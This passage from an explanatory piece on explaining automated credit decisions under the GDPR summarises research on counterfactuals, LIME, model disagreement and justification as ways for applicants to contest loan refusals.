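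The scale makes weak methods look better than they are, because a method with the lowest rating on everything would still total 0.20. Sovrano and colleagues say the scores are a guide to choosing methods and do not prove legal compliance.

### Showing that a decision was wrong

The CJEU linked the right to an explanation to the right to contest a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanation methods are poor tools for contesting decisions. These methods show what the model does, but to find a mistake, the applicant also needs some idea of what the model should do, such as "similar people should get the same decision".

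Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant who earns £29,900, and a counterfactual shows that the model would have approved her at £30,000. If people with such similar incomes should get the same decision, the model is wrong about one of the two cases. But the mistake could be the approval at £30,000, so the counterfactual doesn't show that her refusal was wrong.

LIME provides even weaker evidence. It might show that asking for a larger loan raises an applicant's chance of approval, which seems backwards. If the surrogate is accurate enough, this proves that some of the model's estimates for similar cases are wrong, but the errors may be too small to change any decision. An anchor can conflict with a common-sense rule about what should be enough for approval, and Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a conflict also means the model decides some similar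 case wrongly, though not necessarily the applicant's. All these results assume that the person's intuition is correct, and it may not be.

They propose three other kinds of evidence. The first is disagreement among models that the lender had equally good reason to use, such as models trained with different random seeds. If 60 of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 40 approve her, at least 40 are wrong about her, whichever decision is correct. For a model picked at random,

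$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge \min\{P(\text{approve}),\, P(\text{refuse})\}.$$

This describes the lender's way of choosing a model and can understate the strength of an individual applicant's complaint. If 95 of 100 models approve her and the lender happens to use one of the five that refuse, the lower limit is only 5%, even though her complaint is stronger than in the 60–40 split.

The second kind is a mistake in the applicant's data. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to see the data the lender used and to test a limited number of alternatives on its model. If the lender wrongly recorded that Ana had no steady income, correcting the record would reverse the decision. A counterfactual is strong evidence in this case because it shows that she would have been approved with a steady income.

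The third kind is relevant information that the model did not use. Ana might have a signed contract for a job that starts next month. A loan officer could consider it, but the model has no input for it. Ana would then have to persuade the lender that the contract changes her chance of repaying.

Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people access to all this evidence. The regulation lets people express their point of view, which could include submitting new facts, and one of its recitals calls for measures to correct inaccurate data and reduce errors. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise that training extra models and reviewing submissions would be expensive, and that testing a model could reveal trade secrets. They respond that a lender that cannot support a challenge perhaps should not automate the decision.

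Their further claim, that standard explanations alone do not meet the GDPR's demands, is harder to reconcile with the CJEU's ruling. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how different data would have changed the result. She may need that information to start a dispute, even if it would not be enough to win.

### Justifying the decision instead

Górski argues that lenders should justify their decisions to customers instead of giving them technical explanations of a model. We expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them to the ruling, not a description of which neurons fired. A court that relies on an expert also has to do more than report that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should be held to the same standard. In earlier research, lawyers found the output of explanation methods unfamiliar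 and hard to use. Górski calls technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction", because a lender can comply formally without telling customers anything they can act on.

A justification can also address whether the lender was entitled to use the data behind a decision, which a faithful attribution does not show. If a model refused Ana mainly because of her postcode, an accurate score would reveal this. The lender would still have to defend using her postcode, because the consumer credit directive requires lenders to assess relevant information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances.

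The best reply is that a good justification may have nothing to do with how the decision was actually made. The lender could justify the same refusal by citing Ana's lack of income, without mentioning her postcode. The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" seems to rule this out, and Regulation B's commentary also requires the actual reasons. Górski does not propose abandoning technical explanations altogether, and suggests that a language model could use their results to draft a justification. Someone would still have to check the draft against the lender's model. CK's "equal weighting" explanation was short and easy to read, but the Austrian court saw clear signs that it did not match the assessment that led to her being refused the contract.
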